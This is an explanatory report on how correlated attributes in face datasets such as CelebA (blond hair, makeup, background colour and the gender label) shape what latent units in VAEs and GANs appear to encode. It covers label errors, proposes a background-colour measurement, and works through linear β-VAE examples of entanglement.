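# Correlated attributes in face datasets and the interpretation of latent units

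## What does it mean for a latent unit to encode something?

Generative models of faces are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs to produce new face images or rebuild existing ones. Many of them represent each image as a compressed code, a short list of numbers called latent units. Training doesn't name the units, so researchers later name a unit after the attribute (a visible property, such as hair colour or a smile) that it seems to vary with. These names are less reliable than they seem, because many attributes tend to occur together in photographs of celebrities.

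Suppose a researcher raises one latent unit of a trained model in small steps, and in the resulting images the background goes from dark to light while the face goes from masculine to feminine. The unit might encode background colour, with the change in the face as a by-product, or gender, with the change in the background as a by-product. It might also encode both, or some other property that drives both, such as the overall brightness of the picture or the kind of occasion being photographed. The images would look the same in all four cases, so they can't show which one is true.

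*Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures that mostly show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. If the classifier does badly on birds in the unusual setting, we can't tell why from error rates alone. It may be relying on the whole background, or on one object that tends to be in it, such as a boat. Or the birds themselves may look different in the unusual setting, for instance smaller because they are in flight.

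Some real face models resemble the invented case. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) presents a model with ten latent units, whose labels include background colour, haircut, bangs and baldness, but not gender. *Exploring Biases and Prejudice of Facial Synthesis via Semantic Latent Space* (2021) reports a closer parallel. Researchers fed plain grey images, ranging from black to white, to models that generate frontal faces, and the darker inputs were slightly more likely to yield a female face. In the training data, the men's pictures were brighter on average than the women's, with mean pixel values of 117.4 and 105.4. Cropping the pictures to the face alone left a much smaller gap in the opposite direction (92.3 for men, 94.5 for women), so most of the original gap came from whatever surrounded the face. Lightness is associated with men in that experiment and with women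 in the invented case because the direction depends on which photographs were collected.

### CelebA and its labels

Much of the research on such units uses CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues built from photographs of celebrities (*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, 2014). They say professional photographers took the pictures. A labelling company marked each of forty attributes as present or absent in every image. According to the project page, the dataset has 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Serianni and colleagues misprint the number of images as 2,022,599.

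The labels include hair colour, facial hair, makeup, neckties and smiles, along with judgements such as "Attractive" and "Young". One label, "Blurry", describes the photograph more than the person. None records background colour, so a researcher can use the labels to check whether a unit matches gender, but must measure the background separately to check whether the unit matches that.

Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that the dataset's binary "Male" attribute records how somebody classified a person from appearance, not the person's identity or biological sex. They also note that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the label or what happened in ambiguous cases. In this report, "gender label" means only this annotation.

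### How the models work

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a code, the decoder turns the code back into an image, and training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this training alone makes a poor generator of new images, because nothing in it keeps the space of codes orderly and a code picked at random may decode into a meaningless image. To address this, a variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a distribution over possible codes instead of a single point. For each latent unit, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw, μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution.

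Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here x is the image and z is the code. The left term measures reconstruction, or how probable the decoder makes the original image given codes drawn from that image's cloud. The right term, the compression penalty, measures how far the cloud q(z|x) lies from a fixed reference p(z), in which every unit independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. A unit whose cloud equals the reference for every image adds no penalty and carries no information about the image. To carry information, the encoder has to move the means of different images apart or make the clouds narrower, and either change raises the penalty.

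The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes information in the latent units. At β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. A β-VAE usually has a larger β, which tends to align single units with single attributes but makes reconstructions somewhat less accurate. The objective includes only pixels and the information penalty, with no labels for attributes such as gender or background, so whether two correlated attributes end up in one unit depends on the balance between reconstruction accuracy and that penalty.

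In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a random code into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Training pushes the generator towards images that the second network misclassifies. The basic design has no encoder, so it cannot directly convert a photograph into a code. Single units of a GAN often have no clear meaning either, so researchers look for a latent direction, a line through the space of codes along which an attribute changes. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to train a linear model to predict the attribute from the code, then move the code in the direction that raises the prediction. This can change other attributes too. With a GAN trained on CelebA, *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) found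 that moving along the "Heavy Makeup" direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair.

The invented example at the start was a latent traversal, the most common way to see what a unit does. In Burgess and colleagues' version, the researcher encodes one image, holds every unit but one at its encoded value, moves the remaining unit from −3 to 3 and decodes an image at each step. That range covers nearly all of the reference bell curve. With a GAN, the researcher starts from a random code and can move along a latent direction instead of changing a single unit.

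### Three senses of "encodes"

When a paper reports that a unit encodes gender, it may be making any of three claims. In the predictive sense, one can predict the attribute from the unit's value across a set of photographs. In the output sense, which is the only one a traversal tests, changing the unit's value changes the attribute in the generated image. In the input sense, changing only that attribute in a photograph changes the value the encoder gives the unit.

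One of these claims can be true while another is false. In the example of dark and light backgrounds, suppose that the encoder sets this unit using only the background. Suppose also that the dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and that 60% of the women and 40% of the men have a light background.

The unit then predicts the gender label better than chance. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher value than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. In 36% of such pairs the woman has the light background and the man the dark one, and in 48% the backgrounds match, so the AUC is 36 + 24 = 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is invented, but it is close to results from ordinary photographs. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that a classifier given only the average red, green and blue values of each image reached an AUC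 of 58.0% on COCO and 59.1% on OpenImages, two large image collections. The paper concludes that whenever a model predicts "gender", one should ask what the prediction refers to.

Suppose the encoder sets a unit from the brightness of the background only, in a dataset where women appear more often against light backgrounds. If the other units fully determine the face, raising this unit lightens the background and does not change the face. If they leave the apparent gender partly undetermined, the decoder can lower its average error by making faces on light backgrounds slightly more feminine, and traversing the unit then changes the apparent gender as well.

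The unit does not encode gender in the input sense. Repainting the wall behind a man from dark to light changes the unit's value, but replacing him with a woman in front of the same wall does not. So "this unit encodes gender" is true in the predictive sense, perhaps true in the output sense, and false in the input sense.

Research on VAEs supports the worry. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) warns that a unit may correlate with an attribute yet have no effect on it when the model generates images. Its remedy is to change one unit, decode the result, encode the new image and record which units have changed. This loop may not return the value that went in, because *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a normally trained VAE does not reliably encode its own typical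 images in a consistent way. The output and input senses can therefore give different results even for images that the model produced.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the separation, with one set of definitions for the generator and a parallel set for the encoder. Each set defines two properties. For a generator, a unit is *consistent* with an attribute if fixing the unit keeps the attribute fixed, however the other units change. It is *restricted* to the attribute if changing the unit alone changes nothing else. The paper calls a unit disentangled only if it has both properties, and neither implies the other. The unit in the invented case is restricted neither to gender nor to background, since changing it changes both. In a model with two background units, each could be restricted to the background but not consistent with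 it, because the background could still change through the other unit.

These definitions assume a perfect way to measure the attributes in an image, or a perfect generator that can change one attribute at a time. Such a generator exists for synthetic shapes, but neither exists for celebrity photographs, so researchers often rely on much weaker evidence. For example, Liu and colleagues sorted face images by how strongly a hidden neuron in their recognition network responded, averaged the images in each group, and named one neuron "gender" based on the averaged faces. This is evidence of encoding in the predictive sense. The averages will show any attribute that rises and falls with the neuron's response, whether or not the neuron would respond if only that attribute changed.

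The output sense matters for editing photographs, but the prediction sense matters when someone feeds the codes to a second classifier, because that classifier can infer gender from a unit that records only walls and curtains.

### Correlation, confounding and entanglement

Correlation between attributes is a property of the photographs, and it exists before any model is trained on them. For example, background lightness and gender are correlated if light backgrounds appear more often behind women than behind men.

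Two attributes are confounded, in the strict sense, if a common cause affects both. Suppose awards ceremonies put their guests in front of white sponsor boards and yield more pictures of women, while concerts have dark stages and yield more pictures of men. The kind of event would then affect both the background and the gender of the person pictured, and neither of those would affect the other. The correlation would disappear within ceremonies alone or concerts alone. Beards and gender are correlated for a different reason. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020), varying "beardiness" also changed the gender of the face in three of the four example rows, which the paper attributes to the strong correlation in the data. Sorting those photographs by event would not weaken the correlation much, because men grow most of the beards at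 any event.

Machine-learning papers often use "confounding" more loosely. Serianni and colleagues call an attribute confounding if it correlates with the target attribute in the dataset, so that a model learns its features instead of the target's. This report uses "confounded attributes" in this broader sense, to mean attributes that vary together, so that the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Any claim that they share a common cause needs separate evidence.

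Entanglement is a property of the trained model. A unit is entangled if it changes with two or more attributes and disentangled if it changes with only one. *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions* (2023) gives an example from CelebA, where changing the hair to blonde often turned the face into a woman's. The unit in the invented case is entangled on the output side under any of the four explanations, because changing it changes both attributes.

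Correlated data do not always produce an entangled unit. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) trained a VAE variant on CelebA and labelled its 24 units by looking at traversals. They labelled two units "background" and a separate one "gender appearance", and counted eight as entangled. Entanglement can also arise without correlated attributes. Burgess and colleagues trained VAEs on pictures of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four units, while one with β set to 150 used two.

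Researchers can also remove one attribute from the photographs before training. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, trained a β-VAE on 2,100 greyscale faces, all pasted on the same grey background. A unit that seems to encode gender in that model cannot be encoding background colour, though it could still be encoding hairstyle.

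## Which attributes go together in face datasets?

Most researchers, unlike Higgins and colleagues, leave the backgrounds in their training photographs. Any two attributes that vary together in those photographs can then end up in one latent unit. We can find such pairs among CelebA's forty labelled attributes by counting how often the labels occur together, but background colour isn't labelled, so we have to measure it from the pixels.

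### Blond hair and the gender label

The standard example is blond hair. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the counts for CelebA's 162,770 training images:

| | Labelled "Male" | Not labelled "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 |
| Not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 |

Men make up 5.7% of the blond faces and 48% of the others. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. If hair colour and gender were independent, the training set would contain about 10,200 blond men, seven times as many as it does.

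For two yes-or-no attributes, the correlation coefficient comes straight from the four counts:

$$r = \frac{1{,}387 \times 71{,}629 \;-\; 22{,}880 \times 66{,}874}{\sqrt{24{,}267 \times 138{,}503 \times 68{,}261 \times 94{,}509}} \approx -0.31$$

The numbers under the root are the totals of blond, non-blond, male and female faces. A coefficient of −0.31 is a stronger association than the scale from −1 to 1 suggests, because the coefficient can't get near −1 when one attribute is much rarer than the other. If CelebA had no blond men and the four totals stayed the same, the coefficient would be −0.36. The actual value is close to that because CelebA has almost no blond men.

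In CelebA, 94% of blond people are women, but knowing that a person is not blond is almost no help in guessing their gender. Hair colour alone (blond or not) predicts the gender label with an AUC of 61%.

CelebA's test set has much the same imbalance, with 180 men among 2,660 blond faces. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that this is common, so a model that relies on such a correlation can look accurate in testing. A hair-colour classifier could get every blond man in CelebA's test set wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

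### Bundles of attributes

Several attributes are even more lopsided than blond hair. Women make up 58% of the training images, so if an attribute is unrelated to gender, about 58% of the faces that show it should be women's. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that the share of women is close to 100% for heavy makeup, 96% for earrings, 82% for wavy hair, 65% for smiling, 30% for hats, 21% for eyeglasses and 15% for grey hair. Only a few attributes, such as narrow eyes (56%) and "Blurry" (53%), come close to 58%.

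Some correlations in face datasets are predictable, such as the one between being female and wearing lipstick. The negative correlation between "Male" and "Smiling" is less obvious, and *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) called it unexpected. The bias was visible in the output of an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) also reports a surprising correlation of −0.33 between "Male" and "Young" in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution subset of 30,000 CelebA images. The paper attributes this to dataset bias and then models the two attributes as independent. That assumption is risky in any study of what a trained model does, because the model learns from photographs in which the correlation exists, even though it may not hold for men and women in general.

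The 2026 audit by Park and He gives the fullest picture. They calculated the correlation between every pair of 39 attributes across all of CelebA, leaving out "Attractive". They turned each correlation r into a distance, (1 − r)/2, which is 0 when two attributes always match and 1 when they never do. Starting from single attributes, they merged the closest groups step by step. They chose seven groups because a finer division made the groups only slightly tighter.

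Two of the seven groups contain 30 of the 39 attributes. One has 16, including heavy makeup, lipstick, earrings, blond hair, wavy hair, smiling, "No Beard" and "Young". The other has 14, including "Male", neckties, eyeglasses, grey hair, baldness, double chins and several kinds of facial hair. The remaining five groups are small and loose (brown hair with bangs, for instance), and two of them contain only one attribute each, hats and pale skin. Heavy makeup and lipstick have the strongest correlation, at 0.80. Lipstick and "Male" have a correlation of −0.79.

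Two attributes in the same group need not be correlated with each other. "Young" and "Smiling" are nearly uncorrelated, although both are more common among women. Neckties have a correlation of 0.33 with "Male" but at most 0.10 with any kind of facial hair. So if a latent unit changes with both youth and smiling, the correlation between those two is too weak to explain this well. The unit may instead vary with gender, which is correlated with both.

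*Beyond Identity* (2020) compared CelebA with Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older face collection, and found that makeup, lipstick, earrings and necklaces went together with youth and smiling in both datasets.

The label "Attractive" records the labellers' opinion. According to *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), they gave it to 67.9% of the women and 27.9% of the men in the training set. Park and He asked whether it also goes with different traits in women and men. They assigned each image to the group whose attributes it showed most completely, then fitted a regression to predict the label from group and gender. The estimated chance of being labelled "Attractive" was 75% for women and 28% for men in the youth-and-makeup group, and 6% for women and 10% for men in the group with grey hair and facial hair.

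Women's odds of getting the label therefore fell much more steeply than men's between the two groups. I would treat the size of that gap with caution because the second group contains very few women. When Park and He repeated the clustering without "Male", only 255 of the 21,030 images in the corresponding group showed women. Those women may also differ from the men in the group in many ways, since few can have been placed there because they had beards.

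### How far the labels can be trusted

All these figures are counts of labels, but a VAE is trained only on the images. The figures therefore describe its training data only as far as the labels match the images.

*Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats a description of the labellers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. Other people may not share their idea of "Young" or "Attractive". In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues found in three separate checks that the labels are uneven even for less subjective attributes.

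In one check, two people independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images. They disagreed about gender in 23 images, about blond hair in 101 and about high cheekbones in 512, which is no better than chance. Another check compared CelebA's own labels across 5,068 pairs of duplicate images, some of them edited differently. The labels differed in 12 pairs for gender, 112 for blond hair and 860 for pointy noses.

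Wu and colleagues also compared the original labels with a consensus of two people, but only for the 12 attributes on which their two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. This excluded blond hair. By the consensus standard, 4.2% of the images labelled "Male" were wrong, against 0.18% of the images without that label. Other attributes had much higher error rates, and 43% of the faces labelled "Bald" were not bald. The researchers suspect that cropping explains some of the errors, because the original labellers may have seen a necklace or a tie that the cropped picture cuts off.

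An error rate of 4.2% is harmless for most purposes, but it may matter for blond men. If 4.2% of the 68,261 "Male" training images are mislabelled, about 2,900 of them show women. If those women are blond as often as the other women in CelebA, about 700 of them are blond, which would be about half of the 1,387 "blond men". The real number could be quite different, because the 4.2% comes from 21 errors in 500 images and the mislabelled women may be blond more or less often than other women. Anyone who uses the blond men as a test group should check the images first.

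Some hair-colour labels are wrong. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examined images that a hair-colour classifier appeared to have misclassified and found that many showed blond people labelled as not blond.

Such errors affect the correlation differently depending on who is mislabelled. If labellers misjudged hair colour equally often for women and men, the true correlation would be stronger than the measured −0.31, because random errors weaken a correlation. If they were more likely to label a woman blond than a man with the same hair, the labelling would have created part of the correlation. *Through a fair looking-glass* lists blond hair among the attributes that labellers assigned partly by perceived gender, so this second possibility is hard to rule out.

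Estimates of labeling errors across CelebA vary, partly because they count different things. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) looked at a handful of attributes and estimated that 15% of the images, about 30,000, had a wrong label. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that a third or more of the images have at least one wrong label. *MAAD-Face* (2020) found that 85% of the individual labels it checked were correct. That check used equal numbers of images with and without each attribute, so rare attributes such as baldness, whose positive labels are often wrong, weigh more heavily in it than in the dataset.

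### Attributes that nobody labelled

Researchers can test whether an unlabelled attribute is correlated with gender by hiding everything else in the picture, training a classifier to predict the gender label from what remains, and checking whether it does better than chance. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* used this method on the everyday photographs in COCO and OpenImages. The gender labels came from captions in COCO and from annotators' impressions in OpenImages.

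The researchers first shrank the images, originally 224 pixels wide, until little but colour was left. At 28 × 28 pixels, a classifier trained on COCO images had an AUC of 61.9% in colour and 51.9%, close to chance, in greyscale. At 7 × 7 pixels, where a person is at most a few coloured squares, the AUC with colour was still 59.2% on COCO and 63.9% on OpenImages. On COCO, a classifier given just the average colour of each picture scored only about one point lower.

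A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels still shows whether a scene is dark or light, but it hardly helped the classifier. Overall lightness therefore seems only weakly related to gender in COCO, and most of the signal must come from hue, such as the green of a lawn. The example of a link between gender and light backgrounds would need evidence from other photographs.

Next the researchers covered parts of the picture. The AUCs were:

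| What the classifier could see | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% | not tested |
| The background, with a filled rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| The person's outline alone | 74.8% | not tested |
| The rectangle alone | 58.0% | 62.2% |

The paper's main finding is an AUC of 70.8% in COCO and roughly 63% in OpenImages for pictures with the person boxed out, which it presents as evidence that backgrounds differ by gender. But the rectangle still shows the person's size and position in the picture. Adding the background to the rectangle raises the AUC by about 13 points in COCO but only about one point in OpenImages, or between three and four in another set of the paper's results (from 59.7% to 63.3%). The evidence about backgrounds is therefore strong for COCO and much weaker for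 OpenImages, where most of the signal may come from the person's size.

The researchers suggest that the colours differ because many pictures of men show them on grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. This explanation also fits the sizes, since women take up 18% of the picture in COCO on average and men 13%. A classifier that received only a list of the objects in each COCO picture reached 75.4%, with skateboards and ties pointing to men, and hair driers and handbags to women. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, for example by removing the sports pictures and measuring the colours again. If it is right, the average colour of a picture depends on both the colour of the surroundings and the amount of skin in view.

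These correlations appear in more than one dataset. A classifier trained on COCO pictures with the person covered by a box reached 60.7% on OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages reached 57.9% on COCO.

The paper also tests an existing method that learns to blank out pixels that reveal gender. In COCO, 77% of the pixels it removed were in the background. The paper presents this as a sign that such methods mostly erase the scene, though the background usually covers most of a picture anyway.

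These percentages don't apply to CelebA, where researchers usually crop the images closely around the face. The crop leaves little room for a sports field, and standard alignment makes all the faces about the same size, so both parts of the explanation apply much less. Stages, studio walls and sponsor boards may produce other correlations.

### Where the correlations come from

Some correlations come from who gets photographed. Park and He cite research on films in which the major male characters were mostly in their thirties and forties and the female ones in their twenties and thirties. Collections of celebrity photos will tend to repeat this age difference, which would explain much of the correlation between "Male" and "Young".

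Where celebrities are photographed also affects which attributes go together. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found that many people in CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild have several pictures from the same red-carpet event or awards reception, sometimes in the same clothes or against an identical background. CelebA has about 20 images per person, so a single event with mostly female guests can pair the same backdrop with women in many images.

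Collecting pictures from a different source changes the correlations between attributes but doesn't necessarily remove them. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 face pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and describes it as "inheriting all the biases of that website". The pictures were aligned and cropped automatically and filtered, and paid workers helped remove statues and paintings. The paper also reports far more variety in backgrounds than in CelebA-HQ. But varied backgrounds can still correlate with other attributes, for example if women are shown indoors more often than men.

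A loose crop keeps more of the room or street around the face, and more of the clothes. Cropping can also link gender to the background through hair, because long hair covers more of the area beside the face.

Labellers can also create correlations, since one who finds a face attractive may be quicker to call it young. Park and He say that their audit shows which labels occur together, but can't show whether the photographer, the people who assembled the dataset or the labeller is responsible.

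### Measuring background colour in CelebA

There appears to be no published measurement of background colour against the gender label in CelebA or FFHQ. The closest evidence is indirect. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021) reports that gender classifiers trained on these datasets were biased by lighting and hair length. However, lighting on a face is distinct from background colour, and the experiment tested classifiers with generated faces rather than measuring the photographs. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that the women's backgrounds were slightly darker than the men's in one set of synthetic faces.

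Researchers can add a missing label by hand. Asperti, Colasuonno and Guerra (2023), in *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation*, did this for the direction of light in CelebA, with the help of many students who sorted images by whether the light came from the left, centre or right. A trained classifier would be faster, but *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* generally avoids using one because a classifier's confusion between correlated attributes would cause errors in the new labels.

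Background colour is easier to measure, because it needs no judgement once we know which pixels belong to the background. Serianni and colleagues describe CelebAMask-HQ, a version of CelebA-HQ with masks that outline 19 kinds of facial component. A researcher could use these masks to remove the face and hair from each picture, average the red, green and blue values of the remaining pixels, and fit a logistic regression to predict the gender label from the three averages. An AUC well above 50% on new images would show that background colour and gender are correlated in the dataset.

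The masks must also remove neck and clothing, or a dark suit will count as a dark background. Even a few stray pixels of hair can distort the result. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found an odd cluster of dark values when it measured the brightness of faces with a commercial tool, and suggests that the tool may have included hair in the region it measured. Trimming a few pixels from the edge of the background would help. It would also help to repeat the measurement with only the top corners of the picture, which most hairstyles leave free, because otherwise long hair determines which part of the background enters the average.

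The researcher should also keep all pictures of one person in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the regression can score well by recognizing a backdrop that appears behind the same woman in both sets. CelebA's standard split already does this. The person should be the unit for calculating margins of error too, since twenty pictures of someone on one red carpet are not twenty independent observations.

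The data would still include some people from CelebA who appear only in black-and-white pictures, which the researcher could find and leave out. Websites also alter the brightness of the pictures they post, as the duplicates found by Wu and colleagues show, so the colour measured in a file may not match the wall's real colour. This matters little for a study of latent units, because the model trains on the same files.

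Errors in the gender label would barely change the AUC. At the error rates that Wu and colleagues found, a true AUC of 60% would be measured as 59.6%, assuming the errors are unrelated to the background. A greater limitation is that the three averages capture only colour. A plain grey wall and a sponsor board covered in black and white logos can have the same averages, so an AUC near 50% would not rule out other differences between the backgrounds in images of women and men.

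## Why does training put two correlated attributes into one unit?

When gender and background are correlated in the training data, a VAE can learn one unit for both, even though nothing in its training refers to either. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this happens in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### Two attributes in a linear model

Suppose photographs differ from the average photograph in only two ways. The background is lighter by an amount *b*, and the face is more feminine by an amount *g*. Negative values mean darker and more masculine. Changing *b* alters only background pixels, and changing *g* alters only face pixels. If we write each change as a vector of pixel values, the two vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), because no pixel has a nonzero value in both.

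The variance of an attribute here means how much the pixels differ between images because of it, summed over all pixels. A large region such as a wall can therefore have a large variance even if nobody looks at it. Let the background have variance 4 and gendered appearance variance 1, with a correlation of 0.3. Their covariance is 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.6, which gives the matrix

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

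Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. In this case the variances along the two directions are

$$2.5 \pm \sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.6^2} = 4.12 \text{ and } 0.88$$

The angle θ between the first direction and pure background satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.6}{4 - 1} = 0.4$$

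so θ is about 11°. The first component is 0.98*b* + 0.19*g*, mostly background with a little gendered appearance. The second is 0.98*g* − 0.19*b*.

A linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add, learns these components. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved that at the optimum each of its units corresponds to one principal component, provided that no two components have the same variance. The units in the example are therefore tilted, and each mixes the two attributes.

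The compression penalty then determines which components get a unit at all. The decoder treats each pixel as its own output plus random noise with variance η². If the encoder spends R nats of information on a component with variance λ (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the error along that component can fall from λ to λe^(−2R). The component's share of the loss is then

$$\frac{\lambda e^{-2R}}{2\eta^2} + \beta R$$

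Raising R from zero lowers this sum only if λ is greater than βη². Below that threshold the best choice is R = 0, so the unit carries only noise, an outcome called posterior collapse. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derived this threshold for the full linear β-VAE. They also found that it gave a good qualitative prediction of when components vanish in nonlinear VAEs trained on handwritten digits.

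If βη² is 0.95, gendered appearance keeps its own unit when the attributes are uncorrelated, because its variance is 1. When they are correlated, the second component has a variance of 0.88 and loses its unit, so gendered appearance shows only through the unit that a researcher would name "background".

I chose the threshold to make the effect sharp. The second unit vanishes because of the correlation only if βη² lies between 0.88 and 1, and even the separate gender unit in the uncorrelated case would carry just 0.03 nats. But the example does show how differently the remaining unit behaves under the three senses of "encodes":

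| | Background | Gendered appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the unit across the dataset | 0.996 | 0.38 |
| Change in the image as the unit goes from −3 to 3, in standard deviations | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Change in the unit when only this attribute rises by one standard deviation | 0.85 | 0.08 |

In the input sense, this is almost purely a background unit, but a traversal still changes the face by two standard deviations, which viewers would probably notice. The 11° tilt understates this change because gendered appearance varies less than the background.

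With a weaker penalty both units remain, but each still combines the two attributes. At a threshold of 0.5, a traversal of the second unit changes gendered appearance by 3.7 standard deviations and the background by 0.35 in the opposite direction, so the more feminine faces have slightly darker backgrounds, whereas in the dataset they have lighter ones. A researcher who saw only this traversal could get the direction of the correlation wrong.

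The tilt also depends on how different the two variances are. If they are equal, any positive correlation gives components at 45°. One unit then makes the background lighter and the face more feminine in equal measure, and the other makes the background lighter and the face more masculine. If the correlation is also zero, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA does not favor the pair of perpendicular directions that matches the attributes over any other pair.

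### From linear models to real VAEs

Real VAEs have nonlinear encoders and decoders, so the derivation doesn't apply to them directly. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) explains why they often behave similarly. Rotating the codes doesn't change their reference distribution. We could therefore rotate the whole code, undo the rotation in the decoder and get equally good images from units with different meanings.

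Noise breaks this tie, because the encoder chooses the amount for each unit separately. Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two units, one of which affects the output much more than the other (the squared sizes of their effects are 50 and 3). The encoder can put little noise on the influential unit and more on the other. If we rotate the code by 45°, the squared sizes become 30.5 and 22.5. Both units now need precision, and for the same compression penalty, the error caused by noise more than doubles, from 24.5 to 52.4.

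For nonlinear decoders, they proved under simplifying assumptions that minimizing this error makes the effects of different units orthogonal around each image. They also tested the explanation by letting the encoder correlate the noise across units, which restores the tie. On dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on black, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder.

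Burgess and colleagues had already suggested that a β-VAE uses its limited capacity first for whatever improves the reconstruction most. They trained a simplified model on dSprites, gave it the true attributes and slowly raised the amount of information it could keep. At 3.1 nats it reproduced only the position of the shape. It added size by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. For the same reason, a model may well encode the plain wall in a loosely cropped portrait before the details of the face.

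The reconstruction loss measures pixel differences, whether or not a viewer would care about them. Michlo, Klein and James (2023), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, argue that VAEs disentangle standard test images by accident, because pixel differences in those images happen to match differences in the attributes. They made images of three coloured squares that jump between grid positions without overlapping, so that moving a square changes the same number of pixels however far it moves. VAEs failed to disentangle the positions in these images, and changing the reconstruction loss solved the problem.

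*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021), a later paper from Rolínek's group, provides the strongest evidence that the dataset matters. The group trained a small network to add faint patterns to every image in a dataset. The patterns made an entangled code easier to decode than a disentangled one, while the attributes stayed independent and fully visible. Disentanglement was scored by how much more one unit reveals about an attribute than the next-best unit does. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects in a coloured room, the β-VAE's score fell from 0.60 to 0.09. With random noise of the same strength, the score was 0.66. A method that isn't a VAE scored about the same on the original and altered images.

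So a β-VAE can entangle attributes that aren't correlated. The same work also gives a reason to doubt that the linear result fully carries over to nonlinear VAEs. A linear VAE follows correlations across the whole dataset, but a nonlinear one is more sensitive to how each image differs from its near neighbours. If background and gendered appearance vary separately among similar photographs, a nonlinear VAE could encode them in separate units even if they are correlated across the dataset. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real photographs have a local structure that helps.

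### Why an entangled model can fit better

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on linearity. Its Proposition 1 states that when a dataset's attributes are correlated, a model with independent units, such as a standard VAE, can match the distribution of the data perfectly only if its units are entangled.

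If each unit controls one attribute, the generated attributes vary independently because the units do, and the model produces a larger share of men against light backgrounds than the dataset contains. It gives too much probability to combinations that are rare or absent in the data, which leaves less for the common ones. An entangled model can produce every combination at the right rate. The proof assumes that a smooth, reversible function can turn the true attributes into independent units, which is reasonable for brightness but not for a yes-or-no label.

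The proof also lets us calculate how much worse the disentangled model fits. The smallest possible loss is the mutual information between the attributes, or how much one of them reveals about the other. For two bell-shaped attributes with correlation ρ, this is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

or 0.047 nats per image at ρ = 0.3. In the linear example, it is also the extra information that two separate units would need to reach the same accuracy as the two principal components. The counts for blond hair and the gender label in CelebA give a similar figure, about 0.06 nats.

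Both figures are tiny compared with the 23.8 nats at which Burgess and colleagues' model reproduced simple white shapes well. The proposition shows which kind of model fits best, but that model's advantage may be too small to determine which kind training produces. The network's design or random starting point could easily matter more.

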